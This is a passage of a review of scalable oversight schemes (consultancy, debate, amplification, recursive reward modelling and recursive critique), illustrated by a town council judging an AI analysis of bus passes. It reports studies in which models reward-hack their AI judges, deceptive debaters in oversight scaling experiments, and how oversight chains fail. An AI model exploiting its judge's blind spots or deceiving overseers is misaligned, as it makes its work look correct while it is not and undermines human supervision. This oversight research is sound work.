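# Scalable oversight schemes by design choice, and the combinations not yet tested

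## What scalable oversight is, and the choices that define a scheme

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined it as the problem of making effective use of limited human oversight when training a model. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Both problems persist. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training a model to work out which laws a company has broken from hundreds of pages of its records, with a yes or no for each law. A legal expert could check the answers by reading all the records, but hardly anyone would pay for that to get one training example.

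Researchers have proposed many schemes in response. A scheme (also called a "protocol" or "mechanism") is a complete set of rules by which a weaker party supervises stronger AI agents. The agent is the stronger model whose work needs checking, and the judge is whoever or whatever gives the verdict. Most of the evidence on schemes comes from proofs and experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI lab using a scheme in production.

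### Why a judge who cannot check gives a faulty reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. Where no answer key exists, the score must come from a judge, and a judge who cannot tell whether an answer is correct scores how correct it looks. Suppose the judge approves nearly all right answers and some wrong ones. The score can then rise because the model is right more often or because more of its mistakes are the kind the judge approves, and no one can tell which from the score alone. Researchers call the second case reward hacking, meaning that the reward rises while real performance stalls or falls.

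Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, produced the effect with very small models and school arithmetic. The reward was another language model's confidence that the final answer was correct, and this judge never saw the reference answer. In one pairing, a judge with 3 billion parameters scored a model with 1.5 billion. Over 150 training steps, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.69 to 0.90, while the share that were correct went from 0.61 to 0.59. The model had room to improve, since it gained about 0.05 when Wang rewarded it for correct answers instead. In another case, a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted an answer about how many pictures three children drew that set out every step properly and then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. Nearly all of Wang's judges were at least as large as the models they scored, so a model can learn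 to exploit errors that its judge misses without being far more capable than the judge.

A weaker judge makes matters worse, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). In RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model acts as judge and supplies the reward. The team, at Google DeepMind, trained a model on competition-style mathematics with a smaller model as judge. With a single agent and no critic, the reward kept rising while the agent's accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate. The researchers could see this only because they had reference answers, which they kept out of the training. Anyone who really needs an AI judge has no such answers, and so cannot tell at which step accuracy peaked and training should have stopped.

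Mathematics is also an easy case, because a right answer exists and experts recognise it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a body of experiments implies. On these tasks, approval does not show that an answer is correct. They argue that training for approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. They did not measure this effect, but their argument fits what Wang and Kenton's team measured on easier tasks.

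The same weakness matters outside training, when a person has to accept or reject a single answer. Training can average out a judge's random errors but not systematic ones, and a single decision averages out neither. Asking the model to explain its answer doesn't settle whether to accept it, because an explanation can be plausible without describing how the model reached the answer (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026, *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*). Searching online may not help much either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and warned them that it was right most of the time but not always. After searching online, the participants were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

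### A running example

Suppose a town council wants to know whether free bus passes for job seekers raised employment. An AI agent analyzes the records and returns cleaned data, a lot of code, forty tables, and the main conclusion that the passes raised employment by four percentage points. The council officer who ordered the analysis is not a statistician, but she must decide whether the conclusion follows from it.

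Even trained reviewers do badly at this. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. Of those reviewers, 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions, which is the mistake the officer has to avoid.

Her question also has to be narrow. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents drew opposing conclusions about the same research questions. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics judged most of the analyses on both sides free of major methodological errors, though the reviewers did not agree with each other very well. A pilot study in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) likewise found that AI analysts do not converge on one solution, and that peer review by other AI systems does not remove the differences. So if a second analyst finds that the bus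 passes had no effect, this does not show that the first analyst made a mistake. The officer can hope to establish only whether this conclusion follows from this analysis, not whether every competent analyst would have reached it.

### Consultancy, and the two kinds of gap

The obvious approach is for her to question the agent. It argues for the four points, she asks whatever she likes, and then she decides. This scheme, in which one agent argues for an answer without an opponent, is called consultancy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced it as a baseline for debate, in which two agents argue for opposite answers. Zhang and his co-authors note that ordinary use of a chatbot has the same structure as consultancy.

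In the original version of consultancy, the experimenter tells the consultant which answer to defend, and that answer is wrong half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant therefore scores 50%. In open consultancy, the agent chooses which answer to defend, so a judge who always believes it scores exactly as well as the agent does. With the questions Recchia and colleagues used in their first study, that score would have been 75%, which is much harder to beat. Double consultancy gives the judge a separate argument for each answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also drops the forced defence of wrong answers, to make the comparison with debate cleaner. The officer's situation is open consultancy because nobody told the agent what to conclude.

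She may be at a disadvantage in two ways. Under a capability gap, the agent is better at the task even though both parties see the same material. The officer has every table and line of code but still cannot tell whether the agent compared the pass holders with the right group. Under an information gap, the agent sees material that the judge does not. Privacy rules, for example, might let her see the summary tables but not the individual records. Replacing her with a statistician would narrow the capability gap but not the information gap.

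*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) formalizes the capability gap. Each party has a capability $\kappa$, and its accuracy when answering alone is $f(\kappa)$ for some increasing function $f$. With two agents and a judge $J$, the weak assumption is that at least one agent is more capable than the judge, $\kappa_J < \max\{\kappa_1, \kappa_2\}$. The strong assumption is that both are, $\kappa_J < \min\{\kappa_1, \kappa_2\}$.

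Scalable oversight is ultimately about the capability gap, but researchers have often studied the information gap instead because it is easy to create. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the expert models could read a story and the judges could not. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) covers both tasks like this and tasks in which the judge sees everything but is a weaker model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) hid nothing and relied on strong debaters, with lay people or weaker models as judges.

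A gap in information may not stand in well for a gap in ability. If the crucial evidence is a sentence in a hidden story, an agent can quote it and any judge can read it, but a subtle statistical error may have no such sentence to quote. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats designing studies that imitate the future gap as the core difficulty of this research. It also notes that without hidden information, debate did not significantly outperform asking the weak judge directly.

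### Four choices

Schemes differ in who judges, how they split the task, whether the agents oppose each other, and what the judge has access to.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | one person; a panel; a weaker model; a fixed procedure that consults human judgement at a few points; no judge beyond agreement among answers | 5 |
| Decomposition | none; one step; recursive | 3 |
| Adversariality | one agent; cooperating agents; a free critic; assigned opponents | 4 |
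| Information access of the judge | same material as the agents; less material; an extra power such as tools, internals or rewinding | 3 |

The choice of judge depends partly on cost. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models, and training requires verdicts in the tens of thousands. A panel costs more than a single judge and is worth the extra money only if its members make different mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine model judges from seven model families that was worth about two independent votes after an adjustment for shared errors.

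A fixed procedure is an algorithm that carries out the checking and turns to a human only for particular judgements. Zhang and colleagues note that in the proofs about such procedures, the human's judgements define what counts as correct, whereas an officer who does the checking herself can get a check wrong. Under the fifth option, the scheme compares the agent's answers to related questions and relies on whether they agree, without a verdict on the answer itself.

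Decomposition means splitting a question into smaller ones. Without it, the officer judges the bus-pass analysis as a whole. With one step of decomposition, she gets separate questions about the data cleaning, the comparison group and the origin of the four-point figure. A recursive scheme keeps splitting those questions until each is small enough for someone to answer directly. Bowkis and colleagues attach two conditions: the parts must be easier to judge than the whole, and someone has to put the answers back together. Whether the first condition holds for the hardest tasks is an open question. The second is harder to meet than it sounds because the answers may not be independent. If three reassuring answers all depend on the same guess about missing records, the officer has closer to one reason to trust the analysis than three.

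Schemes range in adversariality from a single agent, through agents that work together to resolve their disagreements, to agents that must argue opposite sides. A free critic, which examines another agent's answer and may agree or object, falls between these extremes. The distinction between a free critic and one that must object is sometimes unclear. Kenton and colleagues tried one prompt that told the critic to confirm correct solutions and another that told it to present the strongest case against every solution. In both cases the critic received a higher reward when the judge sided against the answer, so even the critic that could agree had an incentive to object.

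For information access, the judge may see what the agents see, see less, or have powers beyond reading the material and the arguments. The officer, for example, might have a tool that reruns the code or a way to inspect the model's internal activity. She might also be able to rewind the agent, which means restoring it to a saved earlier state. She could then ask about one table, restore the agent to the moment before the question, and ask about another. The second answer cannot take account of the first question, because the restored agent has no memory of it. Guan and colleagues add that this guarantee fails if the agent can keep notes somewhere that the rewinding does not reach.

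### 180 combinations

Taking one option from each row gives 5 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 180 combinations before any are excluded. One of them is the officer questioning the agent with all the material in front of her (one person, no decomposition, one agent, same material).

The count of 180 depends on how this reference divides the options. Separating panels of people from panels of models would make it 216. A judge that lacks the source records but can rewind falls under "extra power" here, and giving that mixed case its own option would instead make the count 240. What the agents can see of each other's messages could be a fifth choice. The grid is useful because it turns up combinations that nobody had a reason to think of.

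The technique, which Fritz Zwicky called morphological analysis, was developed by Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology. He promoted it from the 1940s until his death in 1974 and applied it to jet engines, among many other things. One lists the dimensions of a problem and the possible values of each, then considers every combination, including the odd ones. Because the combinations multiply, one examines pairs of values and strikes out every combination that contains an incompatible pair. Tom Ritchey, a Swedish researcher who revived the method with computer support in the 1990s, calls this step cross-consistency assessment. The step is often credited to him, but Ritchey (2013), in *General Morphological Analysis*, traces it to Zwicky's "principle of contradiction and reduction".

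*Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) gives formulas for how many pairs of options must be checked for compatibility. Four choices form ½ × 4 × 3 = 6 pairs of choices. Multiplying the numbers of options within each pair and adding the results gives 15 + 20 + 15 + 12 + 9 + 12 = 83 pairs of options to check. If one kind of judge is incompatible with one kind of information access, that rules out 3 × 4 = 12 of the 180 combinations. Ruling out incompatible pairs typically shrinks a field by 90% or even 99%, according to Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, but his examples have thousands of combinations, and a grid of 180 may not shrink as much.

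A pair of options can be ruled out for logical, empirical or normative reasons. Logical exclusions apply when the two options contradict each other. In a study of Swedish bomb shelters, for example, "all get same shelter quality" contradicted a policy of building only in the largest cities. Empirical exclusions apply when a pair conflicts with what people know about the world, and these can change as knowledge or technology does. Ritchey gives the example of a grid of disaster policies that rules out preventing earthquakes, with a note that nobody can do so yet. Normative exclusions apply when a pair is possible but somebody considers it undesirable or bad practice. Ritchey insists on leaving these judgements until the other two are done, so an expensive or unpromising combination of oversight choices stays on the grid at first.

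## Splitting the task without an opponent: amplification and recursive reward modelling

The officer could give parts of her problem to AI helpers and make the final judgement herself. Two schemes from 2018, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, work this way. Both split the task recursively and have one human judge. The AI agents cooperate, since none of them gains by proving another wrong. The schemes differ in the person's access to information. Under iterated amplification, she may see only small pieces of the material while copies of the model read the rest. Under recursive reward modelling, she can see everything but relies on helpers to find what matters.

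Both schemes belong to the history of the field, though Bowkis and colleagues still discuss them as candidates in 2026. Later researchers have mostly tested the schemes' shared assumption that the parts of a hard task are easier to judge than the whole.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, begin with a person $H$ and a model $X$. The person gets a question too hard to answer alone. She thinks of a useful subquestion, asks a copy of $X$, reads the answer, and repeats this a fixed number of times before answering the original question. They write $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the person and the copies working together. They then train $X$ to predict the team's answers. Once $X$ can give those answers directly, the person works with the improved copies on harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

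At the start $X$ answers at random, so the person does all the work and $X$ learns only the answers she can give unaided. With $X$ supplying those answers, she can answer questions one step harder. If all goes well, $X$ ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of the person, although it need not follow the steps such a team would take. One person could never supply enough answers for this, so a second model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers, and generates the training data. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the basic loop imitative amplification and adds a safeguard in which the person and the copies of $X$ also inspect $X$ as it changes during training.

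Christiano and his co-authors tried the loop on five toy problems, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. In one, $X$ had to find where an item ends up after $k$ rounds of the same shuffle $\sigma$. The algorithm used the rule $\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))$, which turns a question about 32 rounds into two questions about 16. Amplification learned all five problems almost as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting algorithm, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. So the loop can work when someone knows how to split the problem, but Christiano and his co-authors acknowledge that they did not test whether people can split real questions.

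For real questions, the paper offers an argument instead. The copies of $X$ only have to help slightly, because if ten together do 10% better than one, $X$ still has something better than itself to imitate. The paper's example is a choice between two designs for a transit system. The person asks about usefulness, cost and risks, and splits usefulness further into which groups of travellers each design serves well or badly. Combining the answers takes value judgements, such as how to weigh costs now against costs later, and $X$ is supposed to learn those as well.

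### Recursive reward modelling

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) use helpers to assist with judging rather than answering. In ordinary reward modelling, a person gives feedback on an agent's work, a reward model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains to score well with the reward model. The recursive version begins with an agent $A_1$ whose task the person can judge unaided. At step $k$, the previous agent $A_{k-1}$ helps the person evaluate $A_k$. To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, for example, the person would use helpers that summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop, and could then score a novel without reading all of it.

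The scheme assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues note that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can be as hard as producing it. They argue that the assumption holds again if the agent must also explain its answer, because an explanation is easier to check than to produce.

They also draw an analogy with logic. An agent that proposes $x$ to a person who checks a condition $\varphi$ is like the formula $\exists x.\,\varphi(x)$. Adding a helper that responds with $y$ gives $\exists x\,\forall y.\,\varphi(x,y)$, and $k$ levels give $k$ alternating quantifiers. Since mathematicians can write nearly every statement they care about with finitely many alternations, the analogy suggests that the scheme could handle a very wide range of tasks. It also assumes that the person can evaluate $\varphi$ quickly and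 without error.

### The bus passes at two levels

Suppose the officer wants to train an agent to analyse schemes like the bus passes. At level one she trains a helper, $A_1$, on narrow questions whose answers she can check. She asks how many people dropped out when the analysis matched the pass register to the employment records. One answer is 40, and another is 1,300, with the row counts before and after the match. She can read row counts, so she prefers the second answer. She trains a reward model on many such choices and trains $A_1$ against it until $A_1$ reliably reports who was in the comparison group, where the four-point figure came from and what happened to missing records.

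Level two trains $A_2$, the agent that writes whole analyses. It produces two analyses of the same records, and the officer reads $A_1$'s reports on them instead of the code. According to these reports, the first analysis compares pass holders with all other job seekers, and the second compares them with people who applied for a pass after the money ran out. She prefers the second, because people who apply may be keener to find work than those who don't. A second reward model is trained on her choice, and $A_2$ is trained against that model. Later, $A_2$ could help her evaluate an agent that designs next year's transport subsidies.

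If she never asks about people who moved out of town, nothing in the reward stops $A_2$ from dropping them, which might account for the four points. Leike and colleagues therefore require an exhaustive list of questions. They suggest that one agent propose the list and another point out what it omits. They leave open whether mistakes grow from level to level. If $A_1$ misreports a comparison group, the officer rewards the wrong analysis and $A_2$ learns to produce more like it. Having several helpers check the same point might reduce such mistakes, if they don't all make the same one.

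$A_1$'s output showed her who was in each comparison group, but she also had to do the hardest part herself, working out why the late applicants made a better one.

### Trials with people and early language models

In 2018, Andreas Stuhlmüller named the underlying assumption the factored cognition hypothesis. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) summarises it as the claim that people can break tasks into small and mostly independent subtasks. In autumn 2018, a group of programmers tested an extreme version. Each worked on a problem for ten minutes and then passed the code and notes to someone who had never seen it. According to *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, they solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole ten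 minutes reading. The work went better when the previous person had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. An organiser later called the trial not particularly informative, because the problems, the teams or the software could each have caused the difficulties.

Ought (2020), a research organisation that worked on factored cognition, ran a more controlled trial with film reviews. An expert read a review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a case for the claim from subclaims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step of the case. A claim passed only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

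The analysis covered 49 cases and 2,722 judgements. Accuracy was 55% when judges saw only the claim, 65% when they saw the claim with quotations, and 69% when the case also had subclaims. The comparison between 65% and 69% matters most here, because judges in the quotations condition saw the whole of a short argument that nobody had split. Ought could not tell whether those two conditions really differed. It also chose the cut-offs for each condition after seeing the results, and accuracy with subclaims fell to 59% under another plausible setting.

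Ought's analysis of the errors is more useful than the averages. Nine false claims passed under that second setting. In eight of them, judges overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing, and eight contained steps that were still complicated. One claim was that a film features high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which suggests teenagers, but the full review showed that they were adults. In Ought's notation, a quotation $q$ can make a false claim $S$ look likely, $P(S \mid q) > 0.6$, while the full text $t$ makes it unlikely, $P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1$. The evidence against the claim was scattered across the review, so no short quotation contained it. Splitting the task gave each judge less to do but also removed evidence the judge needed. Ought expected larger trees and better rebuttals to help.

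Errors also build up with depth. EleutherAI, a research group, gave GPT-3 nested arithmetic problems. When the model worked through them in separate steps, it got 66% right at one level of nesting, 39% at two and 17% at three. When it answered directly, it got 15%, 4% and 2%. The relative gain from splitting was larger at two and three levels than at one, but accuracy still fell with depth. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and newer models make far fewer arithmetic errors, but any scheme that needs every step to be right has this weakness to some degree.

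At OpenAI, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried recursive splitting on a real-world task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, they trained GPT-3 to summarise passages of a novel, then to summarise the summaries, and so on up to the whole book. At each level, people compared two summaries with the model's input text, so they could judge a summary of a book without having read it. Having them read every book would have cost more than 50 times as much per data point. For about 5% of books, the model's summaries matched the quality of human ones. Many of the others left out important details or missed the broader context, much as Ought's judges had. The splitting was also easier than in most tasks, because a simple rule cut the text into chunks and nobody had to think of good subquestions.

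*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* lists later work, much of which has language models split questions to answer them better. Better answers don't show whether a person can judge the pieces.

### Critiques of critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested the related idea that if judging an answer is easier than producing one, then judging a critique may be easier than writing one, and so on upwards. A critic compares two answers to the same question, which is not split into parts, and then gives its own answer. At the next level, a critic compares two critiques and can also see everything from the levels below. Critics may agree with both sides or reject both.

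In the first study, 32 graduates worked on 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for plain answers to 83% for critiques, 91% for critiques of critiques and 94% one level higher. The time per question stayed about the same. However, a verdict at the highest level draws on six earlier pieces of work, and a majority vote among seven plain answers, which takes similar effort, scored 86%. Voting alone therefore accounts for about 20 of the 28 points gained. The last step, from 91% to 94%, is a difference of two questions out of 64. Recursion added more on an English reading test, where plain answers scored 49%, a vote 57% and the highest level of critique 67%.

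Having people judge other people's work doesn't test the capability gap, so the researchers also had the same participants judge a stronger AI model. On harder mathematics questions, the participants scored 44% unaided, 69% after reading two answers from the model, 70% after reading its critiques and 66% after reading its critiques of critiques. On an English test, the corresponding scores were 34%, 67%, 64% and 72%. Nearly all the improvement came from seeing the model's answers, before any critiques. At each level, the participants scored between 2 points below and 9 points above the model's own output one level down, so they added something, but further levels of critique did not reliably add more.

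### How far a chain of overseers reaches

Recursive reward modelling turns each trained agent into a helper for judging the next, so its success depends on a whole chain of verdicts. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how such chains fare. They let language models of different strength play overseer and overseen against each other, and rated each role with the Elo system from chess. An overseer rated $E_G$ beats an agent rated $E_H$ with probability

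$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

They then fitted how skill in each role grows with a model's general rating, taken from a site where users vote between two models' answers. A chain succeeds only if every overseer in it succeeds, so its success rate is the product of the rates at each step.

With debate as the oversight method, the estimated success rate for an agent 400 points above the first overseer was 51.7%, even with the best number of steps in the chain. On the general scale, a 400-point lead means that users would prefer the stronger model about ten times out of eleven. The success rate at that gap is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing, and it falls towards 50% as the gap grows.

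That figure is an extrapolation. The tested models spanned only 274 rating points, and Engels and colleagues tested single steps of oversight and calculated the results for chains of steps from those. They also prompted the models to deceive instead of training them to.

Their mathematics is useful apart from the estimates, because it gives a condition for when a chain helps. Suppose one extra point of general ability buys one point of skill in either role. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the first overseer and the final agent, and let $a$ be the advantage that an overseer has over an agent of equal ability. Their formula for $n$ equal steps then becomes

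$$p(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(\Delta/n - a)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

With $\Delta = 800$ and $a = 400$, one step succeeds 9% of the time, two steps 25% and four steps 33%, but adding more steps lowers the success rate. With $a = 0$, one step is always best, and it succeeds about 1% of the time. A chain therefore helps only if judging is easier than deceiving at equal ability, a version of the assumption that Leike and colleagues made in 2018. Even then, the best chain in this example fails two times out of three. Multiplying the steps' success rates also assumes that the steps are independent, but Engels and colleagues warn that errors at one step may affect the next.

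### Subtasks that stay fuzzy

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that splitting a task removes its hardest judgements. Their main example is assessing whether a new AI system is safe to deploy. One subtask might be to decide how far the results of an experiment on a deliberately flawed model apply to the new system. This subtask is small but still "fuzzy", their word for tasks without clear criteria. They object that existing schemes assume one person can give a clear and correct verdict on every subtask. The officer faces the same difficulty in deciding whether the late applicants resemble the pass holders. Splitting the question further may give her more facts about the two groups without settling how much similarity is enough.

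Their other objection is that the answers may not be independent, which can matter a great deal. Suppose three checks of the bus-pass analysis each miss a serious flaw 20% of the time. All three miss it 0.8% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they always fail on the same cases. Some overlap is likely, because copies of one model share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and studies share methods. The overlap is hard to measure because a group of findings can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. Relying on a few key studies makes the findings easier to combine, but the conclusion then depends on who picked the studies.

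Results from Wen and colleagues show how strong the overlap can be. When Qwen2.5 14B compared two correct answers from the same model, it gave a correct answer 98% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it gave a correct one about 1% of the time. When only one was correct, it gave a correct answer 56% of the time, and two further levels of critique brought no improvement. Qwen2.5 14B is small by current standards, and another small model, Gemma2 9B, recovered from two wrong answers 14% of the time. The trials in which people judged AI could not show the problem at its worst, because the researchers had removed the questions that the model always got wrong, where every copy fails together.

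Proponents offered a partial reply in 2018. Christiano and colleagues require only that a team of copies do somewhat better than one copy, and organisations of fallible people often outperform individuals. Leike and colleagues propose training some agents to look for the mistakes of others. Bowkis and colleagues concede that splitting can remain useful even if some parts stay fuzzy. The reply is stronger for training than for a single decision. A slightly better team gives the model slightly better examples to learn from, although the model also learns any error that the whole team shares. The officer has to decide whether to trust one conclusion, so she needs to know how likely it is that all her helpers missed the same thing.

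Experiments could narrow this disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts try different schemes on tasks that only experts can judge, then checking the results against the experts' verdicts. They also want some of these tasks to have parts whose errors are correlated in complicated ways, to test how well a scheme recombines the answers as well as how well it splits the task.

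## Two experts before one judge, arguing or cooperating

When a task is split, the officer's helpers may all miss the same thing, and none of them gains by pointing it out. She could instead keep the analysis whole and hear two experts who disagree about it. In debate, each expert must argue for one answer, and she picks the winner. In disagreement resolution, a variant from 2026, the experts may change their minds and try to settle the matter before she rules. If both schemes use the same judge and material, and neither decomposes the task, they can differ only in adversariality, which is whether the experts are assigned to oppose each other or cooperate.

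### How a debate runs

A debate starts from a question with two candidate answers. The experimenter assigns one answer to each debater, often at random. The debaters are often two copies of the same model. Each writes an opening statement without seeing the other's. In each later round, they read everything so far, attack the other side's case and add to their own. Neither may concede. The judge gives a verdict after a fixed number of rounds or when she has heard enough.

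Suppose one agent must argue that the bus-pass conclusion follows from the analysis, and another that it doesn't. The first opens by saying that the analysis compares pass holders with people who applied after the money ran out. The second opens by saying that it drops everyone who moved out of town. In the next round, the first replies that it drops them from both groups. The second answers that this removed 2% of pass holders but 9% of late applicants, many of whom had moved for a job. Dropping them makes the comparison group look less employed than it was, which could account for the four points. The officer probably wouldn't have found this herself, but she can follow it once she sees the two percentages.

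Debate therefore depends on a lie being harder to defend than to refute. If that holds, a debater does best by telling the truth, and training models to win should make them more truthful. The scoring in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* shows the incentives. The judge ends with a probability for each answer, and a debater whose answer gets probability $p$ earns $\log_2 p$. The judge earns

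$$\log_2 p^* - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p^*$ is her probability for the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times she asked for another round. A judge who stops at once and says 50% scores −1. After two more rounds, a judge who is 80% sure scores −0.42 if she is right and −2.42 if she is wrong, so she does better to admit doubt than to feign confidence.

Evidence suggests that arguing for the truth helps AI persuaders less than it helps human ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people discussed questions with a language model that argued for a true or a false answer. When people were initially unsure, true and false answers were equally persuasive. False answers were less persuasive than true ones only when people were already confident of the truth, which was uncommon. The experiment shows how easily a consultant can mislead people, but the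 models had no opponent, so it didn't test how much a second expert would help.

### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

The first successful experiments hid the evidence from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, people debated questions about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, but when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the figures were 78% and 80%. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found a clear gain with AI debaters. Human judges scored 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% without help, while model judges scored 76%, 54% and 48%. Picking the more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. In both studies, debaters could show the judge quotations from the story, which software had checked,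 since otherwise a debater could have made up a different story.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. However, when the judge had the same material as the debaters, debate was at best slightly better than letting the judge answer alone. The study also tested debates in which one debater chose its side. The judge noticed a wrong choice much more often in these debates than when a lone consultant made it.

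### Judges who already have an opinion

The officer may well have views about bus passes, especially if she proposed them, whereas nobody has strong views about a story they haven't read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Consultancy did harm largely when a consultant who was wrong contradicted a judge who was right. In that situation, only 39.5% of judges with mainstream views kept the right answer.

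Unlike the AI advisers in that study, the debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment had no reference sources to argue from. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and wrote ten pairs of opposing statements on each. In one pair, about supersonic aircraft, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. They wrote simultaneously because earlier work suggested that judges favour whoever speaks second.

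Each participant first said which statement they believed and how sure they were, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then read one debate, or questioned one consultant, and answered again. Some later discussed the matter with other people or with two AI models. About half of participants started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

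| Procedure | Right at first | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion | Mean confidence, first and last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – | 57, 73 |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – | 58, 68 |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | – | 53, 57 |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% | 56, 71 |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% | 63, 76 |

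The debate group's gain from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, but the consultancy group's change is not, although people in that group became much more confident. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. Chance could explain the difference between the final scores alone (53 of 92 judges under debate and 39 of 80 under consultancy).

The stronger evidence comes from which judges changed their minds. After a debate, 19 of the 54 judges who had been wrong (35%) switched to the right answer, and 4 of the 38 who had been right (11%) switched to the wrong one. After consultancy, the rates were 41% and 44%. So debate mostly changed the minds of judges who had been wrong, while consultancy was about as likely to change a judge's mind in either direction.

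More than four in ten judges were still wrong after a debate. Their confidence helps somewhat to identify which verdicts to trust. Among people who judged a debate on the exact claim, with or without a later discussion, those who reported confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where judges could rely on verified quotations, those who met the same cut-off were right 94% of the time.

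Carro and colleagues also tested whether people learned something more general from the debate by asking one group about a different claim on the same topic. This group's accuracy was 58.4%, close to that of people asked about the debated claim, but not significantly better than guessing.

The questions also have limits. No domain expert checked the statements, and all of them concern facts. The officer instead has to follow a chain of reasoning about data, which may be harder from a few short speeches.

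### Panels of judges

If three judges are each right with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, a majority of them is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = p^2(3-2p).$$

Carro and colleagues tested this by taking people who had independently judged the same debate, afterwards forming 72 groups of three, and calculating how each group would have voted. Under simple majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by each voter's confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest accuracy of any procedure with human judges in the study.

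Much of that gain comes from the debate. In the three experiments that supplied the groups, about 59% of individual judges were right after the debate. The formula gives 63% for a majority of three such judges, almost exactly what simple voting achieved. Only two thirds of those judges ended up in a group, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that the judges' errors were nearly independent. Weighting the votes by confidence got two more of the 72 groups right both before and after the debate, which is too few to show that weighting helps.

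Group discussion did not change participants' accuracy (see table), although it let them explain why they disagreed, which a silent vote does not. The researchers put participants in chat rooms of two to four people with a coordinator who asked neutral questions. Confidence rose by five points during the few minutes of discussion, so a panel that talks may be harder to correct later. If a council can pay for three readers, it is cheaper to have each read the debate alone and then count the votes.

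### Models in place of people

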